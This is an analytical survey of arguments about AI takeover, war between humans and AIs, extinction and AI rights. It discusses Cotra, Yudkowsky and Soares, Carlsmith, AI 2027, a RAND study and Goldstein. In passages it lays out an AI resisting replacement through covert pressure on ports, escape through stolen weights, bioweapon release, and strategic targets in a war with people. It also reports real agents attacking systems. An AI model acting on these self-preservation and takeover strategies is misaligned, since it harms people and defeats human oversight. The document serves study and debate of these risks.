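AIs become able to survive a total war when they no longer need people to keep their machines going. Cotra tests for this by imagining that every human suddenly drops dead. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could then keep making more copies of itself indefinitely. Robots would have to repair the power stations and the buildings that house the chips. To grow, the AIs would also have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build new data centres. Ability alone is not enough, since knowing how to run a power station doesn't help an AI if people operate all of them.

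AIs that killed everyone before they reached this point would doom themselves too. They would run out of electricity long before they ran out of working chips. A data centre that loses grid power can run on generators for perhaps a few days before the fuel runs out. If a tenth of the chips failed every year, half would still work after six and a half years. In a war, the AIs could therefore fight for years without a chip factory but hardly for a week without electricity, so both sides would have reason to fight over power stations and transmission lines first.

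An AI could also start a war before it was self-sufficient if it expected to win quickly and put the survivors to work. Cotra accepts that AIs might take firm control of the world and still depend on people for important physical jobs.

The number of people the AIs need therefore matters as much as whether they need any. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people. To get that many workers in wartime, the AIs would have to conquer or win over something the size of a country. If they needed only a few hundred people, they could bribe or threaten them. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole chain of production, from mines to data centres, and track how the number of people it requires shrinks.

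### How soon AIs could do without people

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

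Lee's first reason is the human body. Hands can feel what they hold and apply just enough force, and a person can work for decades, healing from small injuries. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor can't replace a human worker. Lee also distrusts forecasts that extrapolate from a good prototype. He once wrote that Starship's sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later, the company is much bigger but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no hardware breakthrough.

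His second reason is tacit knowledge, which people have in their heads and hands and never write down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. They would lack what thousands of specialists in Taiwan know, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. This dependence on specialists would be a serious weakness for the AI side in a war. Cotra describes the Taiwanese company TSMC as the bottleneck in making AI chips, so the AIs would have to capture its plants intact and keep the staff at work.

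Cotra replies that robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies, and that their brains are improving fast. She argues that chip companies have a strong incentive to train AIs on what their specialists know, and that an intelligent enough system could learn the rest by trial and error. She also thinks AIs might skip humanoid robots and design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that clever enough AIs would probably find some way, but thinks it could take decades.

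The two are closer on an intermediate stage. Lee thinks AIs could run a society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly as they are told, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He expects this would take tens of millions of people in many places, because someone has to be on site when, for example, a machine jams at a mine in Chile. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

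Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, agrees with Cotra about machine bodies. Operators have used remote manipulators on radioactive material since the 1940s, and surgeons have operated through machines, so a machine under skilled control can already do skilled work, but it lacked a cheap controller. These examples are good evidence about precision but weaker evidence on Lee's point about durability, because people used such machines where no human could go and would accept high repair bills.

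Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast an economy without human workers could grow. He starts from American government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys electricity and ore, and an aircraft factory buys aluminium. Other tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds. He adds the robots and chips needed to replace the workers, then uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the economy's maximum growth rate.

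Physical output could therefore double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Today's economy grows far more slowly because a new factory is useless without people to staff it, so societies consume about four-fifths of what they make. Replacing those workers with robots would be profitable, since a robot that costs $30,000 and does the work of someone paid $30 an hour earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work.

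The calculation starts only once AI can do the thinking that human work requires, and Binder does not believe present systems are close to that. The whole economy would then take several years to double for the first time, because hardly any of the robots exist yet. Electricity generation would take about four years to double. Minerals would not run out, but cheap oil would, and without fossil fuels the doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

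Binder also considers what happens if machines can do everything except one task in 20. Production could still grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could do the last one. This argument is sound for growth, but in a war, workers could stop the entire economy by refusing to do that one task.

### Handing over command

AIs could get weapons much sooner if armed forces gave them command. Fujimoto and Benz apply the argument about gradual disempowerment to the military, where a general who refused to use faster and possibly cheaper AI could look irresponsible.

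The first steps are already part of American military policy. The strategy for joint command has three parts, "sense", "make sense" and "act", and AI is mainly for the second, where it sorts incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. The strategy also aims to bring nuclear command and communications into the system. Defence companies sell software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes how to find and attack targets.

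A person can make the final decision in such a system and still have little control over it. If the software proposes 200 targets an hour and an officer must approve each one, she has 18 seconds for each. She could reject them all, but she wouldn't have time to check them all. An army under attack might then let the software fire unless somebody objects.

Stanislav Petrov is the usual example of the human judgment that could be lost. He was the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when the warning system reported five American missiles. Procedure required him to report an attack, but he judged it a false alarm and did not. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Fujimoto and Benz wonder whether an AI in charge of nuclear weapons could be allowed to disobey in this way, and whether anyone should build a system that is too dangerous to be allowed to disobey.

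Simulations give some reason for concern. In 2024, researchers had five language models play the leaders of rival countries, and all five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly. A later study of 12 models found that some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning did not prevent this. These models are now old, and a model that plays a president in a text exercise might behave differently if it controlled real missiles. The results raise concerns about obedience and judgement, but give no sign that the models were trying to start a war against humanity.

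Some researchers want to ban weapons that act without human control. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country should also insist that its enemies keep people in command, because a hostile general is less dangerous than a machine that pursues military objectives without compassion. Compliance would be hard to check. Inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutrons to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, but no instrument can reveal whether a person or a program really makes an army's decisions. As a possible substitute, Fujimoto and Benz propose research into limits on the computing power used for military AI.

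They go further and claim that no arms control agreement would be enforceable if states relied on models like those in the simulations. The claim is too strong for agreements that limit weapons, since inspectors can count missiles whether humans or AIs command them. But even this older kind of agreement is in trouble. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026, and the ban on biological weapons has never had a formal inspection system.

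Delegation would give AIs weapons, but they would still depend on people for supplies. Soldiers refuel the drones, and factory workers make the ammunition, because they believe they are serving their country. An AI commander that turned on that country would lose their help as soon as they understood what was happening, and would then have only the supplies in its depots. It would also face other countries' AIs, unless they joined it. The AIs of rival armies would have different makers and separate networks, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were nearly all copies of one model.

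### Open war or quiet pressure

An AI that depends on people has better options than war, in which it would be attacking its own suppliers. Suppose an AI runs a country's ports and the government plans to replace it. The AI could slow customs checks so that ships miss their slots. Food prices would rise, and ministers might postpone the replacement without learning that the AI had caused the delays. The power stations would keep running, and the AI could end the delays whenever it liked.

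Quiet pressure works best where nobody else can do the AI's job. If the port has kept enough staff to run the cranes and do the paperwork by hand, the government can switch the AI off and accept slower trade for a month. Quiet pressure also depends on secrecy or patience, because people who discovered the cause might attack the data centres, and a war could begin that way even if no AI wanted one. Open war is more plausible if AIs command weapons but little civilian infrastructure, or if they are close enough to self-sufficient to survive a break with the human economy. Even then, both sides would usually do better with a bargain, if they could find one and trust each other to keep it.

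War also requires the two sides to be fairly evenly matched, and they would no longer be at the late stage of AI development that Cotra calls supremacy. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she describes this as the stage at which AI production would go faster without any human involvement. By then, she expects, every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AIs could trivially take over the world if they wanted to.

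Binder's growth rate gives a rough idea of how long humans and AIs could stay evenly matched. If an AI economy doubled its output every year while the human economy stood still, it would take four years to grow from a quarter of human output to four times as much. If it doubled every two years, it would take eight. Humans could extend this period by mobilising, as American factories did in the Second World War, when growth in fighter production reached 2.8-fold a year. Humans would also have a strong reason to strike early, while the AI economy was still small and needed their electricity.

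## Sudden takeover and human extinction

In the doomsday future, unlike in a war with machines, people lose before they can organise a defence. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. AI comes to far exceed human ability.
2. Its goals conflict with human survival or freedom.
3. It gains a decisive advantage before anyone can stop it.
4. Removing or subduing people serves its goals.

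The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its classic form in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) quotes his thesis that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal": almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any goal, so greater intelligence alone would not make an AI kind.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make the strongest current claim in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and Nate Soares is its president. They define superintelligence as an AI that surpasses every human at almost every mental task, and they expect everyone on Earth to die if any group builds one with anything like today's techniques and understanding. Soares repeated that condition on the podcast Clearer Thinking, so the claim does not cover an AI built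 in a quite different way.

### An AI more capable than people

The case for the first premise rests partly on hardware. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern chip runs through about two billion cycles. A supercomputer can also fill a warehouse, far more space than a brain has inside a skull. These figures describe components rather than the speed of thought, but they make it hard to believe that the human brain is the limit of what is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares add that companies are trying to build superintelligence, and that AIs able to do AI research would speed up the work.

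Fearon, a sceptic, asks how anyone can define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) replies that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. This is correct, but it gives no reason to think the threat is probable.

Intelligence may also bring less power than the premise suggests. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. An AI that outperforms the best scientist might still lose to a large organisation with good equipment and AIs of its own.

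Carlsmith's version of the argument also applies to AI systems short of superintelligence. The systems he describes make plans, understand how power would help them, and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy, persuasion or hacking. In 2026, AI agents proved dangerously good at hacking, but they still failed most research tasks that take a person half a day.

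### Goals that nobody chose

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers cannot precisely choose an AI's goals, because they grow it instead of designing it. A training algorithm adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read the system's goals from those numbers. Training a system to succeed also teaches it to act as if it wanted things, much as a chess program defends its queen. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten restates the worry that developers have been adding superficial tendencies to comply and trusting that the AI is too dumb for mistakes to matter.

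Goals that look harmless in training could become dangerous when an AI has more power. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* gives the example of an AI that learns to make people express approval. In training, it can only do so by helping them. With more control over its surroundings, it might drug them instead. Similarly, humans evolved a taste for sugar and then invented sucralose, which satisfies the taste without supplying the energy that made the taste useful.

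Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that nobody supervised evolution, whereas engineers can pause training, test the system and change it. Their companies also have to sell something useful and obey the law. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics say their work will destroy the world, complain that the book offers parables and analogies instead of evidence. Bostrom's thesis doesn't settle the matter, because it covers only what is possible in principle, and the AIs that people actually build might still tend towards certain goals.

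People could also use AI to solve the alignment problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to discover how to align a superintelligence would be too clever to trust, and that people could not tell its good proposals from its bad ones. Kraus finds it hard to rule out an intermediate stage when an AI has useful ideas about alignment and can still be trusted not to kill anyone.

The incidents of 2026 support a weaker claim than the premise. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had not learned in training to respect limits, but their goal still came from people.

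### Winning before anyone can respond

Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity fighting a superintelligence to "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing a modern army. The cavalry would lose to weapons it could not have imagined. A superintelligence could also copy itself in minutes and think far faster than its opponents.

They illustrate this with a story about an AI called Sable, which steals its own weights, runs a copy that nobody monitors, gets access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Then it improves itself into a superintelligence, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, and covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels.

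Kraus observes that each step gives people a chance to stop it. Better security might keep the weights from getting out or keep Sable out of the laboratories, and cheaper AIs could read its messages for signs of a plot. Kraus also finds the people in the story implausibly passive. Sable can solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but its makers do no real safety testing, and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years. In reality, OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents within days, although it had missed warnings beforehand, which is closer to the story.

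The decisive advantage depends on people being unable to learn enough from weaker AIs beforehand. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks the book's thesis into four claims that must all be true. One, irreversibility, is that the first lethal failure is final and that the AI hides its misalignment until people have lost control. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers can learn from weaker AIs, but compare this to testing a Mars probe only on Earth. Kraus replies that they never explain why there should be a sharp break between AIs that are safe to study and the first one that can kill everybody. If abilities grow in small steps, lessons from one model should mostly carry over to the next.

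Carlsmith expects people to correct some serious failures. If AIs stole money or seized infrastructure, for example, people might contain the damage and tighten the rules. Nuclear accidents led several countries to cut back on nuclear power, and people have refrained from cloning humans mainly for ethical reasons. Correction takes time, so it works worst if AI abilities rise very quickly. It can also fail when abilities rise slowly, if safe systems remain more expensive than risky ones.

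A superintelligence would probably also share the world with many other capable AIs. If those AIs worked for people, they could help stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to collude against people instead, because nobody will have aligned them either. Much of the disagreement about a decisive advantage is therefore about alignment.

### What an AI would gain

An AI could harm people without hating them. It might kill them because they could try to switch it off or build a rival, or to take the land and energy they use. It could also kill them as a side effect, for instance by heating the planet with its factories.

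The stronger an AI becomes, the less reason it has to kill people to protect itself. An AI that is only slightly ahead has good reason to fear people but may be unable to defeat them. One that could defeat them easily has less to fear, and could remove most of the remaining danger by controlling the supply of advanced chips, which would limit human freedom but kill nobody. Whether it would still kill everyone depends mainly on whether it wants the resources people use, and whether it would spare people if it had to give up little to do so.

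An AI also has peaceful ways to gain power, such as selling goods and services. So this premise makes it more plausible that an AI would subdue people than that it would exterminate them, at least until robots can do the work it needs.

### Carlsmith's estimate

In 2021 Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, split a similar argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, so that he could multiply the probabilities.

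| Premise | Probability, given the rows above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| **People can build powerful, planning AIs at a feasible cost** | 65% | 65% |
| **They have strong incentives to do so** | 80% | 52% |
| **Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive** | 40% | 20.8% |
| **Some AIs seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage** | 65% | 13.5% |
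| **This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power** | 40% | 5.4% |
| **That loss is an existential catastrophe** | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Anyone who now takes the first two premises as true would get about 10% by multiplying his figures for the other four.

Carlsmith's numbers in the fourth and fifth rows imply an 8.1% chance that AIs do more than a trillion dollars of damage, equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and people then stop them before they take over. He thought a failure on that scale was more likely to end in recovery than in permanent defeat.

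He had limited confidence in the numbers. With low and high values for each premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. A long chain of premises can make the answer too low, because people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability. The chain also leaves out catastrophes that happen in other ways, such as power-seeking by AIs that nobody had strong incentives to build. The 5% covers more than extinction, because the fifth premise is also true if everyone survives but permanently loses power.

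### From a laboratory to takeover in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) try to show how each step would lead to the next, which a chain of probabilities doesn't do. Their detailed scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

OpenBrain concentrates on AIs that help with AI research. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 lets the company improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace, and the safety team finds that this model might be able to escape and survive on its own. The Chinese government, which has pooled the country's AI research, plans to steal OpenBrain's weights, so neither side wants to slow down.

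According to a summary of *AI 2027* on the Effective Altruism Forum, AIs do most of the research later in 2027 and the pace reaches ten times normal, so a year's improvement in algorithms takes about five weeks. The company then creates Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and is misaligned.

*AI 2027* has two endings. In the "race" ending, the AI persuades people to give it a larger role, which they wanted to do anyway. Its opponents lose credibility, and it gains so much influence over the American government that a shutdown becomes very unlikely. The United States uses the AI to build robots quickly. Once there are enough robots, the AI releases a biological weapon that kills all humans, then colonises space. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, and the government combines the leading AI projects under outside oversight.

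In the race ending, the AI cooperates with people to get their labour until it has robots to replace them. It attacks and kills people only after that, when it has already taken political control.

A scenario this detailed is unlikely to come true exactly as written. If a story has ten independent details and each is 80% likely, the chance that all of them happen is about 11%. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through specific events is still useful. The forecasters also warned that their uncertainty increases substantially after 2026, and that the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

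### How the forecast has held up

In February 2026 two members of the team checked their predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% of the predicted pace. Annual revenue at the company with the highest revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but AI sped up AI research less than they had expected. One of the two later commented at Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the forecast.

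In the original scenario, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence happens during 2027. At 65% of the pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The graders also expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which moves the step to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

These grades concern the speed of progress and hardly test the later steps that make the scenario lethal. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong commented that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong.

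The graders had wrongly expected OpenBrain's rivals to be three to nine months behind. The real gap between the top American companies looked more like zero to two months, which bears directly on whether a decisive advantage is possible. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore explores a version in which two competitors are only one month behind. Several AIs of similar strength could check one another, or they could fight over a world in which people no longer matter much.

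Even a short lead might be decisive if progress became very fast. If research ran at ten times the normal pace, a one-month lead would equal ten months of ordinary progress in algorithms. But the lead would help in a takeover only if the leading AI could turn better algorithms into real power before its rivals caught up a month later.

### Why killing everyone is hard

Michael Vermeer, who studied last-resort measures against rogue AI for RAND, also led a three-person team there that asked whether an AI that wanted to exterminate humanity could succeed. He describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. They then tried to prove themselves wrong by examining nuclear war, disease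 and climate change as routes to extinction.

A nuclear war would be cataclysmic, but it would probably not kill everyone. Nine countries have just over 12,000 warheads, too few to target everyone or to make all farmland radioactive. Even if an AI aimed them at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

A pandemic is more dangerous, but a single disease would have to kill almost everyone to cause extinction. If it killed 99.99% of the world's 8.3 billion people, 830,000 would survive, and the RAND team thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. To leave only 5,000 alive, it would have to kill 99.99994%.

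The team concluded that a combination of diseases could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, and that an AI could help spread them around the world quickly. But reaching everyone would be difficult. If one person in 10,000 lived in a community that cut itself off in time, the same 830,000 people would survive however lethal the diseases were, and the AI would have to hunt them down by other means.

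Ordinary global warming would leave some habitable places, perhaps near the poles. However, industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the weight of plastic people produce each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to organise production on that scale without international monitors or anyone else stopping it.

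The RAND team identified four things that an AI would need for any of these plans:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people, since it would have to finish the job after society collapsed

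The team concluded that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of these. The last is self-sufficiency, and Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI will achieve it.

The RAND team looked only at dangers that people already understand. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that a superintelligence could invent others, as Sable does. That possibility makes the study less reassuring, but nobody can check how well an unknown weapon would work. The team studied how hard it would be to kill everyone but did not ask whether an AI would try, so its findings are little help in estimating the probability of extinction. They also don't rule out outcomes almost as bad, such as an AI keeping a few thousand survivors under its control forever.

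### Takeover, speed and survival

Some people who talk about doom mean literal extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilisation, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints. In extinction, no living humans remain. In irreversible collapse, people may survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and even prosperous but have lost any real influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it. Relying on AI, or temporarily handing it decisions, does not count as disempowerment if people can still take the decisions back.

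Their analysis borrows from engineering the habit of asking which safeguards would have to fail. For a catastrophe caused by an autonomous AI, these would include alignment, testing, containment, government oversight and attempts to intervene. Even if all of them failed, people might still survive and recover. Evidence that one safeguard is weak therefore doesn't establish the whole path to extinction. In a simplified notation, the total risk is

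R = C × (1 − Q) + D

where C is the probability that AI contributes to a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, Q is the probability that humanity then avoids all three endpoints, and D is the probability of reaching an endpoint without such a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers. As an illustration, if C is 10%, Q is 90% and D is 3%, the total risk is 4%, and three-quarters of it comes from futures without any catastrophe. A slow and permanent loss of influence belongs in D, so an estimate that considers only disasters would miss it.

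Whether AI takes over, whether it does so suddenly, and whether people die are separate questions, and the answers can combine in several ways.

| | Does AI take control? | Is it sudden? | Do people die? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Race ending of *AI 2027*** | Yes | Influence grows over months, then the killing is quick | Everyone |
| **Nuclear war that an AI starts** | Not necessarily | Yes | Very many, but probably not everyone |
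| **Tegmark's benevolent dictator** | Yes | It could be | Not necessarily |
| **Gradual disempowerment, milder outcome** | Yes, though perhaps no single AI does | No | Not as a result |

These distinctions affect which precautions would help. Stores of food and better disease monitoring could save people in a catastrophe, but they would do nothing against an AI that kept everyone healthy and permanently under its control.

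### What would have to fail for separate realms

Separate realms could exist only if at least one of the four premises were false, and their likelihood would depend heavily on which one. If AI never far exceeded human ability, people could probably keep most of it as a tool. If its goals did not conflict with human survival or freedom, it might live apart from people, but it might just as easily keep working for them or govern them kindly, as the Minds do in Banks's novels.

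If AIs were powerful and hostile but had no decisive advantage, separation could come from a stalemate. Carlsmith briefly considers cases in which an AI has so many backup copies that people could remove them all only by shutting down the internet, or controls weapons that would make further fighting too destructive. People might then confine the AI to a limited domain and share power with it. He thinks the situation would already be dire by then, and he doubts the arrangement would last, because an AI with long-term goals would keep looking for ways to gain more power. He still thinks sharing power might eventually be right if people chose it knowingly and no AI forced it on them.

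A lasting separation is more plausible if the fourth premise fails, so that AIs could defeat people but would gain nothing by removing or subduing them. An AI with no reason to kill people might still want to subdue them to stop them from building a rival, and it could do that by inspecting every laboratory and chip factory on Earth. People would survive, but they would not have a realm of their own. The merged mind in *Neuromancer* leaves people alone, but Gibson doesn't say what it would do if the Turing Registry built another AI to destroy it.

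## Whether independent AIs would fight, trade or keep apart

Two sides that want the same land, electricity or chips can bargain instead of fighting. Most disputes between states end without a war, and political scientists have a theory that explains both this and the exceptions. A conflict between humans and AIs would have several features that make bargains fail.

### Why both sides usually lose by fighting

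The political scientist James Fearon set out the theory in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He starts from the fact that war destroys things. The two sides could avoid this destruction by dividing what they are fighting over in roughly the proportions a war would produce. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies this to AIs that have roughly human abilities and whose goals conflict with people's.

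Suppose that the prize is worth 1, that the AIs would win a war with probability 0.6, and that fighting costs each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the AIs and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to humans. Any peaceful division that gives the AIs between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both. In general, the AIs' share, x, has to satisfy

p − a < x < p + h

where p is the AIs' chance of winning, a is what a war costs them and h is what it costs humans. The range is as wide as the two costs added together, so a deal is easier to find when war is more destructive.

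A weak side can't expect much from such a deal. If the AIs were certain to win, they would accept no less than 1 − a, so people could keep at most a share equal to the damage they could do. Bargaining theory doesn't apply to conflicts as one-sided as a person stepping on an anthill, so Goldstein leaves out AIs that are vastly stronger than people.

How far the theory applies also depends on how united the AIs are. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, discussing *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, thinks that a sufficiently powerful human or AI with no concern for others would plausibly try to take control. The commenter finds the outcome hard to predict if the AIs are divided or care about people even partly.

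### Disagreement about who would win

A bargain can fail because each side expects to win. Suppose a war would lose each side the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize, and the AIs put their chance of victory at 0.8 while humans put it at 0.4. The AIs then demand at least 0.7 of the prize, and humans offer them at most 0.5. With these losses, no deal is possible if the AIs' estimate is more than 0.2 above the humans' estimate.

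Goldstein expects large disagreements about who would win. Hostile states have often fought each other before and know roughly what weapons the other side has, but nobody has fought a war against AIs. Biological weapons may not harm them, and nobody can convert a model's score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. METR already struggles to measure the length of tasks the strongest models can complete, and a war would test far more than their skill with software.

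People might also fail to see that they have an opponent. Somebody who thinks of AIs as tools will assume that humans are certain to win, and will offer the AIs no more than a tenth of the prize to avoid a war. An AI could make the opposite mistake of believing that a real crisis was a simulation, and would then expect to lose nothing by going to war. Claude Mythos 5, for example, persuaded itself that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real computers.

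Better tests and war games would help, as would AIs that weigh evidence in ways people recognise. But both sides would also have a reason to bluff, which works best when nobody can check their claims.

### Promises that a stronger AI would break

A commitment problem can lead to war even when both sides agree about their odds of winning, because one side may expect the other to break any deal later.

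Suppose humans and AIs divide a prize worth 1 in each of four periods. Whoever wins a war takes that period's prize and all the later ones, but a war reduces each side's total payoff by 0.1. The AIs' chance of winning is 0.6 in the first period and 0.95 afterwards.

If humans fight at once, they can expect 0.4 × 4 − 0.1 = 1.5. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first period. From the second period on, a war would be worth only 0.05 × 3 − 0.1 = 0.05 to them, so AIs that dictated the terms would never have to offer more than that. Peace is then worth at most 1.05 to humans. Even if humans were the better negotiators, peace would be worth at most 1.25 to them, still less than fighting at once, because the AIs could get 0.95 × 3 − 0.1 = 2.75 by fighting in the second period, which leaves at most 0.25 for humans.

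This leaves both sides worse off. An immediate war is worth 2.3 to the AIs. If they instead took 60% of every prize, they would get 2.4 and humans would get 1.6. The AIs would agree to such a deal in the first period. But in the second, they could expect 2.75 from breaking it and only 1.8 from keeping it, and nobody could enforce it.

Some historians think that Germany went to war in 1914 to fight Russia before it could grow stronger. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent a shift in power. Goldstein expects AIs to gain power faster than any state has. Their abilities improve as developers add data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AIs may increasingly improve themselves.

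The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If the AIs' chance of winning rose in steps to 0.72, 0.84 and finally 0.95, a war in the second period would still be worth 0.28 × 3 − 0.1 = 0.74 to humans. The AIs would then have to give humans only 0.76 of the first prize to make waiting as good as fighting. Goldstein cites Fearon's later finding that rational sides can often bargain their way through a gradual shift. A cap on AI abilities could also make peace possible, in this example by keeping the AIs' chance of winning from rising above 0.8.

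Some deals are hard to make because the deal itself would shift power. AIs would be weaker in every later negotiation if they accepted an off switch, and so would people if they let AIs improve themselves even a little.

### Borders that both sides can see

Two sides at war can still agree on limits, often without talking. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that they settle on lines everyone can recognise, such as a coast, a river or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. These limits usually need some symmetry, as when each army spares the other's cities partly because it has cities of its own.

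Goldstein points out that AIs might have no cities, civilians or territory. Their data centres may be in human cities, where people could not bomb them without killing other people. He suggests giving AIs a state with its own territory, for example in Antarctica, so that any conflict would be about its borders and less likely to turn into total war.

This is the most literal version of separate realms, and Antarctica, unlike the Australian outback in *Overwatch*, has no permanent residents to drive out. But people could enforce the border only against machines they could find, and AIs could keep hidden copies elsewhere. The AIs in Antarctica would also need shipments of fuel and spare parts until they became self-sufficient. People could cut off those supplies in a dispute, which would give the AIs a strong reason to stop depending on them. People would then lose much of their bargaining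 power, which is the same commitment problem as before.

### AI rights as a way to keep the peace

Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. It has no rights or duties, and the owner can copy, change or delete it. Some American states, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, have gone further and passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI. Companies are not human either, but they can make contracts, own property and sue in their own names.

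Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that treating AIs as property makes war more likely. An owner has good reason to replace an AI that shares 40% of the owner's goals with one that shares 80%. The AI expects this and has good reason to resist, and the police and the government would then side with the owner. The owner benefits from the shutdown, but everyone shares the danger if the AI fights back.

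Fear can therefore start a war even if neither side wants one for its own sake. In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, Totschnig (2023) complains that writers on AI risk have neglected this possibility because they focus on AIs that carry out a badly chosen objective.

Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. The table gives the AIs' payoff first. The numbers show only how each side ranks the outcomes.

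| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

The AIs in *Neuromancer* and the people around them end up in the bottom right corner of the payoff table, where neither side attacks. In this game that outcome would not last, because either side could raise its payoff from 3,000 to 5,000 by attacking first. Threatening to punish the AIs would not deter them, since they already expect people to shut them down.

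A right not to be deleted would be a fragile solution. It could work if people still made AIs work for them but treated them well enough to raise the AIs' payoff from 0 to 1,500, leaving people with 3,500. The AIs would then rather obey than fight for 1,000, and people would prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they get by leaving AIs alone. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have only 3,999 to share. The AIs would need more than 1,000 of it and people would want more than 3,000, so no division would work. AIs would also find such rights hard to trust, because people would gain from weakening them later.

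Salib and Goldstein therefore propose rights that would let humans and AIs create new value and share it. AIs could make contracts, own property and sue people who damaged them. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time, which it could use as it liked. Property rights would stop people from confiscating its earnings, and the right to sue would stop them from dictating terms by threatening to destroy the AI.

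A contract not to go to war would be worthless, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. Courts can enforce small deals, though, and the two sides can make such deals repeatedly. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, each has earned more than 5,000 after 1,667 trades. A side that attacked would give up all later trades, so patient sides would rather keep trading.

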